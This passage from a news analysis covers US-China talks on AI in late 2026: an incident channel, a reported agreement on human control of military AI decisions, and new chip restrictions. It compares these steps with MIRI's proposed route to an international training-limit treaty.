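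Experts do not expect the talks to produce comprehensive rules, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might be close to the most that US-China relations allow. The United States is ahead, but in his view China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Gan's model, too, agreements are harder to sustain when rivals have similar computing power.

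After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua said Xi had called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. That aim is broader, but it does not specify how either country would check on the other.

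TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that Trump also said he and Xi had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms, which he didn't describe in the reported remarks. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. An international body that could veto American training runs would fit that description.

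Competition over chips continues alongside the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers can rent. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Under an agreement like MIRI's, by contrast, coalition members could normally buy chips from one another as long as inspectors tracked every sale.

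The talks resemble the early steps in MIRI's suggested route to a treaty. In that plan, the two countries begin by promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each tracks the chips on its own territory. They then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They test inspection methods together and negotiate limits on training only after taking these steps.

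The United States and China have agreed to a channel for incidents, but have not publicly promised to announce training runs, count chips or admit inspectors. Their leaders are likely to meet in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That meeting should give them another chance to discuss AI.
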